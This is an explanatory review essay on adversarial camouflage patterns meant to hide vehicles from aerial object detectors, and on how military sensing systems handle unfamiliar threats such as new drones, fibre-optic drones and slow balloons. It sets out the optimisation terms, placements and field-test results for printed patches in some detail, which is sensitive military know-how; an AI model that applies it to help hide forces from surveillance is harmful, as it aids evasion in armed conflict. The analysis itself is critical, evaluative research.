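*N* measures how far the pattern's colours are from printable ones, and *V* measures how much fine detail it has. The weights *a* and *b* set how much attack strength the designer will give up to keep *N* and *V* low.

Both studies attacked the detector YOLOv3, which gives each of thousands of overlapping boxes in an image an object score, its confidence that the box contains an object. They computed patterns to lower the highest score, because one confident box is enough to raise an alarm. Lowering the score of a typical box would achieve little, since most boxes contain only road. To calculate how each dot of the pattern affects the highest score, the attacker needs white-box access to the detector or to a stand-in.

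The attacker does not know from what angle or in what light a camera will record the vehicle. The computer therefore pastes the pattern into many images, randomly varying its size, rotation, brightness and contrast, and adjusts it to lower the detector's average score. The resulting pattern works in more conditions but is much less effective. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured this loss on 24 simulated aerial images, using a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. Patterns computed separately for each image defeated the model in all 24. A single pattern for every vehicle and viewpoint defeated it in 14, and in 10 when the pattern also had to be printable. Only the two lower figures are relevant to real use, because a driver cannot repaint a vehicle for each video frame.

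**Printable colour.** A screen can show colours that no printer can make. For every dot in the pattern, *N* takes the distance between the dot's colour and the nearest printable colour, and adds up these distances:

*N*(*P*) = sum over all dots of the distance to the nearest printable colour

Most studies take the printable colours from a generic list. Shrestha and colleagues instead printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found the printed colours about 46% less vivid than requested. Using this duller palette reliably strengthened the attack on three of six pixel-marking models and weakened it on two of four detectors, and the researchers could not explain why.

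**Fine detail.** *V*, which engineers call total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring dots:

*V*(*P*) = sum over all dots of √(*h*² + *v*²)

where *h* and *v* are the differences in colour between a dot and its neighbours to one side and below. A smooth pattern has a low *V* and a speckled one a high *V*. Speckle is of little use to an attacker because the camera blurs it away. In the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, each pixel covered 5.6 cm of ground, so a pattern 2 metres wide was only about 36 pixels across. If the pattern has 256 columns of dots, about seven columns blur into each pixel before the detector processes the image.

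Too much smoothing also makes the pattern less effective. With no limit on detail, Woo and Lee reduced the detector's object scores by 33% on average. A moderate limit raised the reduction to 81%. With a very strict limit, the pattern became almost a single colour and the reduction fell to 47%.

### How much any object on a car achieves

Woo and Lee tested three placements by pasting patterns into photographs of a street. The first was on a car's roof, the second was three strips around the car, and the third was strips along only the car's two sides. For comparison, they pasted in random patterns of the same shape and size. Without any pattern, the detector's average precision on these images was 56%.

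| Placement | Score reduction, computed pattern | Score reduction, random pattern | Average precision, computed pattern | Average precision, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 73% | 29% | 6% | 20% |
| Around the car | 86% | 21% | 7% | 27% |
| Two sides only | 67% | 16% | 11% | 40% |

The pattern around the car reduced the detector's score the most, by 85.51%. It works without covering the car because a detector also learns from what usually surrounds a car, such as road texture and shadows.

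Woo and Lee attribute the fall in detection mainly to the computed patterns. The score reductions support this, but the average precision results do not. A random pattern on the roof lowered average precision from 56% to 20%, and a computed one lowered it to 6%, so the random pattern alone produced nearly three quarters of the drop. For the strips around the car, the share was about 60%. The choice of measure also affects their conclusion that training a pattern on simulated rain, snow and fog does not help. Patterns trained this way reduced scores less than patterns trained without simulated weather, but reduced average precision slightly more.

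A random pattern can do this much because it covers the edges and windows that the model uses to recognise a car, and because few cars in the training data had a large coloured sheet on the roof. The pattern causes a distribution shift, as tyres on a bomber's wings do.

These figures are also a limited guide to modern detectors, because YOLOv3 dates from 2018. Woo and Lee chose it partly because it reports a separate object score, which makes the attack easy to analyse. Recent versions of YOLO no longer calculate that score, so the Fraunhofer researchers had to target a different one. They computed their clothing patterns on one version of YOLOv10 and then tried them on several versions of YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. Compared with random patterns, these lowered average precision by a mean of 37 points, ranging from 18 for the most robust model to 51 for the least. Newer detectors are therefore still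 vulnerable in digital tests, but the size of the effect has to be measured for each one.

Shrestha and colleagues made the comparison with an ordinary object central to their study. They simulated a city and flew a virtual camera over it at heights of about 20 to 60 metres. Their thirteen test conditions covered eleven models, one of which they tested with three different text prompts. The attacker had white-box access to two of the models, and the other results depended on transfer. A test counted only if the model had found the vehicle without a pattern, and the attack succeeded if the model then lost it. For each attack they ran a size-matched control, in which the vehicle carried an ordinary cargo marking of the same size that nobody had optimised. The net success rate is

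net = success rate of the computed pattern − success rate of the control.

The results for the four detectors were:

| Detector | Plain marking | Computed pattern, screen colours | Computed pattern, printable colours | Higher net rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (white-box) | 3.4% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 1.9 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 2.1 points |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 1.9 points |
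| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.3% | 4.1% | 2.6 points |

The attack's net success rate was at most 2.6 points against any detector (+0.026 in the paper's notation). With printable colours, the plain marking accounts for about nine tenths of the apparent success against FCOS and YOLOv8n, and a little over a third against Faster R-CNN. The 5.3% figure for FCOS is therefore misleading on its own, because the computed pattern added almost nothing.

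An object on the roof can even help the model. Models often missed part of the simulated box truck's large, featureless roof. Adding a plain grey square improved one pixel-marking model's outline of the truck in 96% of images, presumably because the square gave the model something to recognise.

Computed patterns may be able to defeat a detector more often than these low rates suggest. Shrestha and colleagues required their patterns to look like plausible cargo markings, which left the computer little freedom in designing them, and they tested on only three vehicles. The same patterns did better against several pixel-marking models. The highest net rate was 60 points, although that model had found only 27% of the vehicles in the first place.

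The net success rate also depends on the choice of control. Against one pixel-marking model, the printable pattern succeeded 12.7% of the time and the control, a cargo marking, succeeded 0.1% of the time, a net rate of 12.6 percentage points. A grey square of the same size succeeded 8.2% of the time, so using it as the control would have reduced the net rate to 4.5 points.

The defender needs to know whether a detector misses a truck because of the computed pattern on its roof board or simply because a board is there, since the remedies differ. If any board causes misses, the detector needs training images of vehicles with objects on their roofs, but such images may not help if only one computed pattern causes the misses.

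### From the screen to the street

Early work on aircraft tested patterns only in digital images. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) pasted computed patterns onto overhead images of planes. Patterns much smaller than a plane could hide the whole plane from a detector, and one pattern worked on several types of plane. Random patterns of similar size had a much smaller effect. The team left printing the patterns to future work.

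Du and colleagues computed patterns for two places in Australia, a side street filmed from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park filmed from a drone at 60 metres. They then put printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of real cars and filmed again. In the side street, the roof patterns cut the detector's object scores by 66% to 80%, in sun and shade and with the cars parked or moving. Printed strips around the cars cut them by only 57% for a grey car and 25% for a white one, although strips had worked better in digital tests.

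Woo and Lee present the same reversal as their own finding, but they did not add a second field test. All eleven printed results in their table, and the numbers of video frames, match those Du and colleagues published in 2021, and the table's caption cites that paper. Woo and Lee do offer a useful explanation, which is that a roof pattern moves with the car and stays in view, while strips on the ground work only if the car stops in the right place and the camera records all of them. This remains a plausible guess, because there were only two printed tests of the strips.

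Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern, so their street results can only be compared roughly with digital controls. In the side street, digital random patterns on the roof cut scores by 29%, far less than the printed patterns did, which suggests that the computed design still helped after printing. The evidence from the car park is much weaker. Digital random patterns cut scores there by 51%, while the printed patterns cut them by 49% on a grey car and 25% on a white one. Only a blue car showed a clearly larger cut, of 79%, but it was parked in the shade and its score was lower than the others' to begin with. The comparison is loose because the images and averaging methods differ, but on two of the three cars in the car park there is no sign that the computation helped.

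Lowering a car's score hides the car only if the score falls below the detector's threshold. In the photographs that Du and colleagues chose as illustrations, two cars in the car park scored above 0.9 without patterns, and 0.315 and 0.396 with them. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss both cars, but one with a threshold of 0.3, the lowest score that Planet passes on to its customers, would still report them.

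Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested printed patterns in a California desert and found no video frame in which one worked as intended. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, they attached patterns to a Jeep, laid others along its route, and filmed 22 videos from a drone, mostly at about 120 metres. The patterns targeted four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. In digital tests, by contrast, the larger pattern cut average precision from 71% to 2% for one version and from 45% to 0% for another.

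The difference in scale largely explains this failure. One of the patterns was 160 pixels wide and fitted to satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 cm of ground, so at full scale it would be 48 metres across. The team printed it 1.2 metres across, about 40 times smaller. When they shrank a pattern on the screen by only about a tenth, its effect disappeared. They had also left out most of the averaging over sizes and angles that is meant to help a pattern work outdoors. They did vary the size of one pattern at random, from half to double, but that falls far short of a factor of 40. The printed patterns still produced false detections in close-up phone photographs, so printing had not ruined them.

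The two trials therefore tested different attackers. Du and colleagues gave theirs the detector, photographs of the street where the attack would happen, and the height of the camera. The attacker in Hartnett and colleagues' trial also had the detector, but used patterns computed for the wrong scale and landscape. An army hiding trucks from drones would probably fall between the two. It knows its own roads and can estimate how high the drones fly, but it cannot choose the height or angle from which they see the trucks.

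In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) report a better result for the attacker. Their patterns lay around the target without covering it, and transferred well between several aerial detectors. This conflicts with the poor performance of ground strips in the Australian street and suggests that placement and design matter a good deal.

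Shrestha and colleagues ran a physical test in 2026, on toy-sized die-cast vehicles. They photographed two models from above with and without a printed pattern, some indoors and some on a driveway, at distances that imitated a drone's height. Of 24 pairs of photographs, 21 fell within the range of simulated heights. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 unmarked photographs, and also in all 21 with the pattern. No successes in 21 attempts gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of

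1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133.

The true success rate could thus be as high as 13.3%, which is above the 12.1% rate in the simulation. The test did not detect transfer, but it does not rule it out. If the true rate were 12.1%, 21 failures in a row would still happen about one time in 15.

Even this bound may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and photographs from the same position tend to succeed or fail together. If each position counts as a single attempt, the bound rises to about 35%. The authors warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors. They also had one success, which they left out because the camera was closer than in any of the simulations. They cite the Jeep trial and Woo and Lee as independent studies that support the same conclusion, but only the Jeep trial is independent, because the printed results in Woo and Lee come from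 the Australian cars.

Distance weakens the patterns in simulation as well. With the camera pointing almost straight down, one pixel-marking model missed the vehicle in 69% of tests from below 30 metres and in 4% from above 50 metres. The Hornet reportedly picks up targets from 300 to 500 metres, but these distances can't be compared directly with the simulated ones, because a longer lens can restore the lost detail. The effect depends on how many pixels the pattern fills, which the drone's designers decide.

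### Whole surfaces and infrared

A roof pattern doesn't work against a camera that looks from the side. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, success against one pixel-marking model was 29% when the camera looked nearly straight down and zero at angles beyond 60 degrees. The Fraunhofer researchers describe an earlier design that covers the whole vehicle and was intended to work from many viewpoints. Its developers tested it on a 3D-printed model. The Fraunhofer researchers note that such designs still look suspicious to people.

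Their own results on clothing suggest that coverage matters a lot. When they pasted a rectangular pattern on to photographs of people, a computed pattern lowered average precision by only 2 to 6 points more than a random one did. When the pattern covered all of a person's clothes, the difference was 32 to 43 points. The two tests used different images, so coverage may not explain the whole gap.

A full-coverage pattern is harder to keep effective. When the researchers recoloured a finished pattern with another camouflage palette, it lost most of its effect, and even a single colour could be changed only slightly without weakening it. The researchers did not print any patterns, but outdoors, mud, fading and a different batch of paint would all change the colours. A large painted surface also has curves, doors and canvas that move, so the camera may never record the pattern as designed.

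Designers can also compute patterns to fool detectors that use thermal cameras, which paint may barely affect. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* describes earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, who made clothing from aerogel, a very light insulating material. The aerogel blocks body heat in a computed pattern that looks like a QR code, and the clothing fooled thermal detectors even when the wearers moved. Vehicles are harder to disguise than people because their engines, exhausts and tyres heat up by different amounts as they drive, so a pattern that worked on a cold truck might not work an hour later.

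### Whether an enemy could rely on such patterns

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) is a study for RAND, an American research organisation that advises the Pentagon. It concludes that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US forces than academic research implies, because they require too much knowledge and simpler methods are available. Du and colleagues, however, call physical attacks a realistic threat. Danks's argument in IEEE Spectrum about determined enemies supports their view, although its examples date from 2018 or earlier and it was not a reply to RAND. The two sides make different assumptions about access, cost and reliability.

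RAND's own experiment is more favorable to attackers than its conclusion. The team trained a simple model to sort small pictures into ten categories, which it did with 73% accuracy. An attacker with white-box access cut this to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the model's design nor its training data, and had to build a stand-in, still cut it to 18%. Keeping the design and training data secret therefore preserved only 10 percentage points of accuracy. The test was easy for the attacker, who could alter every pixel of the picture, which is impossible with a printed pattern. But Shrestha and colleagues had white-box access to RetinaNet and still gained only 1.9 points over a plain marking. Access to the model did not make the main difference in either experiment. Outdoors, knowing the camera's height, angle and lens may matter more. This information was available in the successful Australian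 trial but not in the Jeep trial.

Computing a pattern takes little hardware. Hartnett and colleagues used one desktop computer. Zhang and colleagues see size as the main difficulty, and estimate that an enemy might need patterns as large as football fields, which would be too big for moving vehicles. Their estimate assumes aircraft at 25,000 feet viewing targets from as far as 250 km away, so it does not apply to low-flying attack drones such as the Hornet. The roof sheets in the Australian street were smaller than a door.

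RAND also argues that nets, ordinary camouflage and decoys defeat detectors at lower cost. This is plausible, but neither the RAND report nor the Jeep study compared these methods with printed patterns. RAND did compare simple and computed attacks on voice recordings. Lowering the sampling rate cut a speaker-identification system's accuracy from 82% to 32%, while a sophisticated computed attack cut it only to 70%. However, the computed attack was built to fool transcription software. The control tests above support RAND's argument better, because random patterns and plain markings that cost only a board and some paint often caused much of the drop in detection.

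**Reliability.** Zhang and colleagues argue that even a pattern that works 99% of the time would fail against video. At 30 frames a second, a detector that finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100 finds it about every 3.3 seconds, which they consider enough for good software to track it. This assumes that each frame is an independent attempt. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and the failures will cluster when the drone changes height or direction. Acting on such rare detections would also cause false alarms, because a harmless object that the detector mistakes for a truck in 1% of frames would trigger an alarm as often as the real vehicle.

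RAND's point about several sensors is stronger, because a printed pattern doesn't change a radar image or an intercepted radio signal. A defender who combines these sources with video can still find the vehicle, but a small drone with one daytime camera has no other sensor to use. Danks would rely on people instead, since a pattern that defeats software rarely fools a person. This helps only if someone watches the original video instead of waiting for the software to flag something.

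Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. The RAND scenario has one valuable target that must stay hidden from a camera, a radar and radio interception, and a single good detection defeats the attacker. A supply officer with 100 trucks only needs to lose fewer of them. A pattern that works a quarter of the time could be worth painting on them, but the best result Shrestha and colleagues measured, 2.6 points, would hardly be noticeable.

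To decide between these cases, a trial would need full-size vehicles, printed plain markings as controls, and a detector of the kind armies now use. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a 12.1% success rate from zero would take about 100 pairs of photographs from a fixed position. A military test range could take these in a few days.

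## Threats the detector was never trained to recognise

A computed pattern hides a vehicle that the detector already knows. Opponents also field weapons that are missing from the training data altogether.

### What is new about a new threat

A threat can be new in different ways. A drone that the detector was trained to recognise may arrive in fog, which is a known threat in new conditions. A drone model that appears in no training image is a new type of threat. An ordinary drone that takes off from an oil tanker instead of a field is a known threat used in a new way. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, calls a change of conditions a covariate shift and a new class of object a semantic shift. Neither term covers the tanker launch, because the drone may look the same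 to the sensor as it always has.

New conditions alone can make a detector miss most of its targets. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added synthetic fog at ten densities to videos of drones filmed from the ground. A detector trained on clear skies found 92% of the drones in clear images but only 38% at the third-lightest fog level. It located the drones it found as accurately as before, but its confidence scores dropped, so most drones fell below the detection threshold. Training on a set of images that was half foggy improved detection at every fog density but lowered average precision in clear weather by about 9%. The fog was thickest in the middle of each image, where camera operators had kept the drone. With evenly spread fog, performance fell less but followed the same pattern.

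A change of scenery can also make a model less accurate. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a model to name 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. It was right 97% of the time on new images from the two scenes in its training data, but only 23% of the time in three other scenes. In a separate test, with training and test images drawn from the same scenes, Shaya blanked out the vehicles. The model still named 63% of them correctly, compared with the 2.5% expected from guessing, so it had learned to use the background as well as the vehicle. Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes only to 31%, so the background explains only part of the loss.

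Tests on drones' radio signals have the same weakness. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) used a public collection of radio recordings to test whether a model could tell two drone types apart. The model scored 0.74 out of 1 when pieces of the same recording could appear in both the training and test data. The score fell to 0.46, no better than chance, when the test used only recordings left out of training. There were only eight recordings, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a developer who ran only the first test would have believed that the model could tell the drones apart.

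Some researchers argue that only new classes matter in practice, because a good classifier should handle new conditions. Rainey and colleagues reply that such classifiers do not seem to exist yet, and Shaya's results support their view.

A known threat used in a new way can defeat a defence even if its detector works perfectly. LBC's *RAF jets report mystery drones over Britain* describes a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies on a Russian drone campaign between August 2024 and February 2026. The institute inferred that the drones had probably taken off from tankers carrying sanctioned oil, and it called the campaign a strategic failure of allied air defence. Britain's defence ministry says reported sightings are not necessarily hostile. If the institute is right, training the detector on more images would have done little to protect a base whose sensors faced the wrong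 way.

### Why a fixed list of classes fails

A classifier with a fixed list of classes has to divide its confidence among them. Suppose an invented model knows tanks, trucks and launchers. For each image it calculates a raw score *z* for every class and converts the scores into confidences:

confidence in a class = e^*z* for that class / sum of e^*z* over all classes

A clear picture of a tank might get raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, which the formula turns into 94% for "tank". An unfamiliar vehicle might fit all three classes badly and get −5, −8 and −9. The formula again gives 94% for "tank", because it depends only on the gaps between the scores, which are the same in both cases. The percentage therefore doesn't show that the vehicle fitted none of the classes well.

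Detectors that search a whole image can also give a new weapon a low score for every class and discard it as background, because developers train them to ignore anything that is not on the list of classes. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) measured both outcomes on everyday photographs. Detectors often drew a box around an unknown object that resembled a known class, as a fox resembles a dog, but tended to label it as that class. They mostly ignored objects that resembled nothing in the training data.

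A wrong label does not always matter. A detector that mistakes a new attack drone for a Shahed still alerts the gun crew, but one that mistakes it for a bird raises no alarm.

Adding training images of most vehicle types can make a model worse at naming the rest. In the hardest of Shaya's tests, a model trained on low-angle images of all 40 vehicle types and steep-angle images of only 30 had to name vehicles seen from the steep angle. It named the other ten types correctly 9% of the time, compared with 22% when it was trained without any steep-angle images. It gave 89.5% of the images of those ten types the name of one of the 30, whereas random guessing would have done so 75% of the time. According to Shaya, the model had come to treat the steep angle itself as a sign of the 30 types. It named the 30 correctly 69% of the time, so a user would have had little reason to worry.

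Shaya concludes that a gap in the library results in a confident misidentification. But the experiment counted only labels, so it does not show whether low confidence scores would have revealed the errors. The ten types were also known ones in new conditions, whereas a wholly new type could not have been labelled correctly.

One way to handle threats outside a detector's fixed list of classes is to let the model describe what it sees in words. *DroneGround* (2026) combines image recognition with a language model and withheld every gun-related payload from training. According to the paper, a conventional detector failed on these payloads because it had no class for them, while the new model often described "a drone carrying a payload" or something similar. Such descriptions are vague, but they are enough to prompt someone to check the image again.

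### Flagging the unfamiliar

The simplest warning sign is low confidence. If no class gets high confidence, the software flags the input for a person to check. This fails on the invented vehicle above, which the model classifies as a tank with 94% confidence. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists a variant that uses the highest raw score instead. This would separate the real tank, which scores 4, from the invented vehicle, which scores −5, but it would not help with a new weapon that looks like a tank, because that would also get a high raw score.

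Another approach adds "unknown" to the possible answers. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) states formally that a classifier of drone radio signals must return the correct label for every example of a known class and "unknown" for every other example. This is difficult because all the training data come from known classes, so they do not show where the boundary between known and unknown classes should lie.

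OpenMax, a standard method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, is not clearly better than simply flagging inputs on which the classifier has low confidence. Researchers compare such methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a large test on photographs. On images very different from the training classes, OpenMax scored 0.89 and low confidence scored 0.85. On images that resembled the training classes, a harder test and closer to the problem of spotting a new truck among known trucks, OpenMax scored 0.75 and low confidence scored 0.76.

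A third family of methods measures how far an image is from the training data. Before its last step, a model reduces each image to a list of numbers, and images it processes in similar ways have similar lists. Rainey and colleagues flagged any image whose list was further from those of the training images than the lists of about 99% of familiar images are. They tested this on four models that identify ten types of military vehicle in radar images. The models were trained on simulated images with heavy noise added.

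| Test images | Share flagged as unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same noise | 1–2% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% |
| Real, from a much steeper angle | 82–96% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% |

The method flagged up to 92% of the simulated images without noise, but the models still identified the vehicles in them well. The models did worse on real images from similar angles, yet the method flagged far fewer of those. On the steep-angle images, the model for which the method flagged the most images was also the most accurate of the four. An operator who discarded every flagged image would therefore lose many correct identifications. The method flagged every photograph of a small object, but a military radar would never encounter such an image.

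*Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler* (Kulhandjian and Aslanyan, 2026) reports a test much closer to the military problem, though on simulated data. The radar picks up 5G phone signals that bounce off a drone, and the spinning rotors leave a characteristic trace in the echo. The researchers trained a model to recognise two quadcopters, a fixed-wing drone and a bird, then tested it with a racing drone and a six-rotor drone that were not in the training data. A second program, which had drawn a boundary around the known types, scored how far outside it each target fell. The researchers compared four ways of preparing the training data.

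| Extra training examples | Known types named correctly | AUROC for unknown drones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 0.452 |
| Real examples with noise and shifts | 91.0% | 0.508 |
| Synthetic, generated from class labels | 78.0% | 0.455 |
| Synthetic, generated from rotor physics | 91.1% | 0.557 |

The best model identified known targets correctly 91% of the time but was barely better than chance at noticing an unknown drone. The models' ranking on unknown drones was also unstable. In a second experiment with the same two drones held out of training, the physics-based model scored 0.489 and the label-based one 0.630, where 0.5 is chance. When only the racing drone was held out, the physics-based model scored 0.245, meaning that the drone looked more familiar to it than a known target did about three times in four.

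Kulhandjian and Aslanyan nevertheless call physics-based training the key to handling unknown drones. They base this on a different measure, how cleanly the two unknown types separate from each other. The physics-based model scored 0.965 out of 1, but the model with no extra examples scored 0.970. In any case, sorting unknown drones by type is useful only after someone has noticed that they are unknown.

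Once added to a detector, these methods usually check only the boxes that have already passed the threshold. Montoya and colleagues found that detectors using them correctly flagged about 14% of unknown objects that resembled the training classes. For the most unfamiliar objects, the figure was about 3% with most methods and about 9% with those based on distance. Most of the unknown objects had no box to check. The exact figures will not apply to drones, because the photographs showed animals and household objects and the most unfamiliar group involved a different training set. Drone detection will still face the same obstacle, since no method can flag a box that the detector has discarded.

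Shaya proposes a way to catch errors without improving the model. A radar's operators know the angle from which it took an image, so software can calculate how far that angle is from the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate type, and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large. In Shaya's tests, accuracy averaged 57% with a gap of 15 degrees and 26% with a gap of 45 degrees, so the check would catch many errors. It works for new conditions that are recorded, such as angle, season or weather, but it cannot reveal a new type of weapon seen from a familiar angle.

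The National Academies concluded in 2023 that models cannot reliably spot unfamiliar data. Newer tests give little reason to revise that conclusion, at least for a new drone or truck that looks somewhat like those the model was trained on.

### Lowering the threshold

If the detector gives a new drone low scores, the quickest remedy is to lower the score at which it flags an object as a threat. In a hypothetical example, the same area as before contains 10,000 objects, 9,980 of them harmless, but all 20 threats are now drones of a new type.

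| | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate for the new drone | 20% | 70% |
| Drones reported | 4 | 14 |
| Drones missed | 16 | 6 |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 5% |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 499 |

The defender finds 10 more drones and gets about 399 more false alarms, or 40 for each extra drone. The trade is worth making if

10 × cost of a missed drone > 399 × cost of a false alarm,

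that is, if a missed drone costs more than about 40 false alarms. When a false alarm means that an analyst looks at a second image for half a minute, 40 of them cost 20 minutes, and almost any defender would pay that to find an attack drone. When each alarm sends up a fighter with a missile, hardly anyone would.

The answer also depends on how common the new drone is. If only 2 of the 20 threats are new, and the lower threshold raises detection of the other 18 from 90% to 95%, the defender finds about 2 more threats in all, with roughly 210 additional false alarms for each. In the first days of a new weapon, nobody knows which of these situations they are in.

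Analysts' time is also a limit, as it is when an enemy sends decoys. In the example where all the threats are new, the current threshold produces about 104 alarms, and analysts who check them all find 4 drones. If they can still check only 104 after the threshold is lowered, and they take the 513 alarms in random order, they will find about 3. To find 4, they would need time for about 147 alarms. If they check the highest scores first, they will still find the original 4, because the original 104 alarms are at the top of the list, but they won't reach the extra drones further down.

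A defender can limit false alarms by lowering the threshold only where the new drone is likely to appear. If half of the drones cross a sector with a tenth of the harmless objects, lowering the threshold there finds 5 more drones for about 40 more false alarms, or about 8 for each additional drone found. This depends on knowing the enemy's routes, and it stops working if the enemy notices and changes them.

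Better training can avoid this trade-off. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage, 2026) reports tests of a microphone-based detector with its threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of one-second clips of background sound. On recordings made with other equipment in other places, some of them of other drones, the detection rate averaged 82.5% but varied widely between sets. On the hardest set, a model trained from scratch detected only 16.6% of the clips containing drones. A model trained first on general sounds, and then on drone recordings varied to imitate other microphones, noise and rotor speeds, detected 66.2%.

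That gain is about as large as the one in the hypothetical example, and the allowance for false alarms stayed at 1%. Reuter and colleagues found similarly low false alarm rates on recordings of traffic and everyday noises absent from the training data. But this kind of training has to happen before the new drone arrives, while a commander can lower a threshold the day it appears.

### The balloon and the radar filter

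North American air defence made a similar trade-off in February 2023, using conventional radar software rather than a trained model. The Heritage Foundation (2024), an American think tank, writes that the radars covering the United States can detect targets moving at 25 to 3,000 knots. To keep cars, birds and weather off the screens, controllers can set a minimum speed, called a velocity gate, and the software drops anything slower. A balloon drifts with the wind, so it can move too slowly to pass the gate.

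The gate did not hide the Chinese surveillance balloon that crossed the United States that month, according to General Glen VanHerck, who commanded NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence organisation. Two days after a fighter shot the balloon down, he said that NORAD had been aware of it as it approached Alaska, and had not attacked because it showed no hostile intent (transcript in Erickson, 2023, *Off-Camera, On-The-Record Briefing on the High-Altitude Surveillance Balloon Recovery Efforts*). NORAD had missed earlier balloons, which intelligence agencies identified afterwards from other sources. VanHerck called this a "domain awareness gap" and did not say what had caused it.

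NORAD then went back through its radar data and changed the filter. One of its generals told Canadian MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the new setting let through slower objects and ones with weaker radar echoes. He accepted that this risked more false contacts, from birds or dust, but said it had probably allowed NORAD to detect the objects that followed. In the Department of Defense's *Off-Camera, On-The-Record Briefing* (2023), held on 12 February, VanHerck gave the same explanation but added that everyone was now looking harder. Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because they happened together.

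Fighters shot down three more objects with heat-seeking missiles between 10 and 12 February. The White House's *President Biden on the United States Response to Recent Aerial Objects* (2023) gives the intelligence agencies' view that they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or research institutions. The radar had detected real objects, but the forces that received these extra contacts could not identify them. Pilots flew past too fast to describe what they saw. A more sensitive filter needs an easy way to check what it lets through, which NORAD lacked that week.

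Balloons of this type were also not new to everyone in the US military. The commander of US air forces in the Pacific said in DefenseScoop's *Post-balloon saga, US defense leaders ‘know a lot more’* that his people had been seeing such craft for a year and a half to two years beforehand. So one command knew about the balloons while another still had its radars set for bombers and cruise missiles. Research on unfamiliar inputs can't fix that, but sharing information between commands might.

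NORAD could see why the velocity gate dropped slow objects and could change it within days, because a person had set it. A detector that has learned to score slow objects low has no equivalent setting to change. If developers train a detector on radar data that has already passed through a velocity gate, the training data will contain no slow targets, and opening the gate later would feed the detector objects unlike any it was trained on. Changing the gate also does not extend radar coverage. In 2024, testimony on openparliament.ca still described balloons as hard to identify because coverage did not reach far enough beyond the coasts and over northern Canada.

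### Drones with no radio link

Many counter-drone systems detect a drone by the radio signals that pass between it and its operator. Ukraine turned to drones that trail a fine optical cable because Russia was jamming the radio ones, and Russia soon copied them, according to *Terrorists and criminals misusing ‘dark’ drones could cause carnage, expert warns* (Dalton, 2025). The cable carries the commands and the video, so a radio detector receives no control signal, and lowering its threshold does not help. These drones are a new threat type for radio detectors but not for cameras or microphones, which record a fairly ordinary small drone.

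Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine found a way to beat Russia's unjammable drones* (2025) describes how Ukrainian troops located Russian drone crews by spotting the fibre behind a drone as it shone in bright sunlight and following it back. In February 2025 a Ukrainian team traced a web of fibres to a Russian hideout south of Vodyane, in the Donetsk region, and bombed it. By May, without anyone planning it, the method had largely stopped working in the busiest areas. So many old fibres lay across the fields, many of them leading to abandoned positions, that troops could no longer tell which to follow.

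Defences elsewhere were slow to adapt. UNIAN's *Британцы ищут способы "приземлять" дроны на оптоволокне* reports that UK Defence Innovation, a government body, was still asking companies how to detect and stop fibre-optic drones in April 2026, more than a year after the raid near Vodyane. The article adds that drone-detection radars do not work on them either, which is doubtful as a general claim because radar relies on echoes from the drone's body and rotors, not on a radio link. Echodyne, an American radar company, told Dalton that most important sites were ill-equipped to detect these drones. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the British request suggests that its concern was reasonable.

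### New weapon or attack on the detector?

Suppose an enemy builds a drone that cruises at 20 knots, just under the 25-knot limit that the Heritage Foundation published for American radars. The drone is a new threat type because no training data include it. If its designers chose that speed to escape detection, it is also an adversarial attack. The defender mainly needs to know whether the enemy designed the drone in response to the detector.

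One way to tell a new threat from an attack on the detector is to ask whether the enemy would have built the same thing if the detector did not exist. The enemy would still have built the fibre-optic drone, because its purpose was to defeat jamming and its radio silence was a side benefit. The Chinese balloon was slow by nature, and although VanHerck believed that its operators had planned its route to use the winds, their aim was to pass over places they wanted to see. The enemy would not have painted stripes on a truck without the detector, so the stripes count as an attack.

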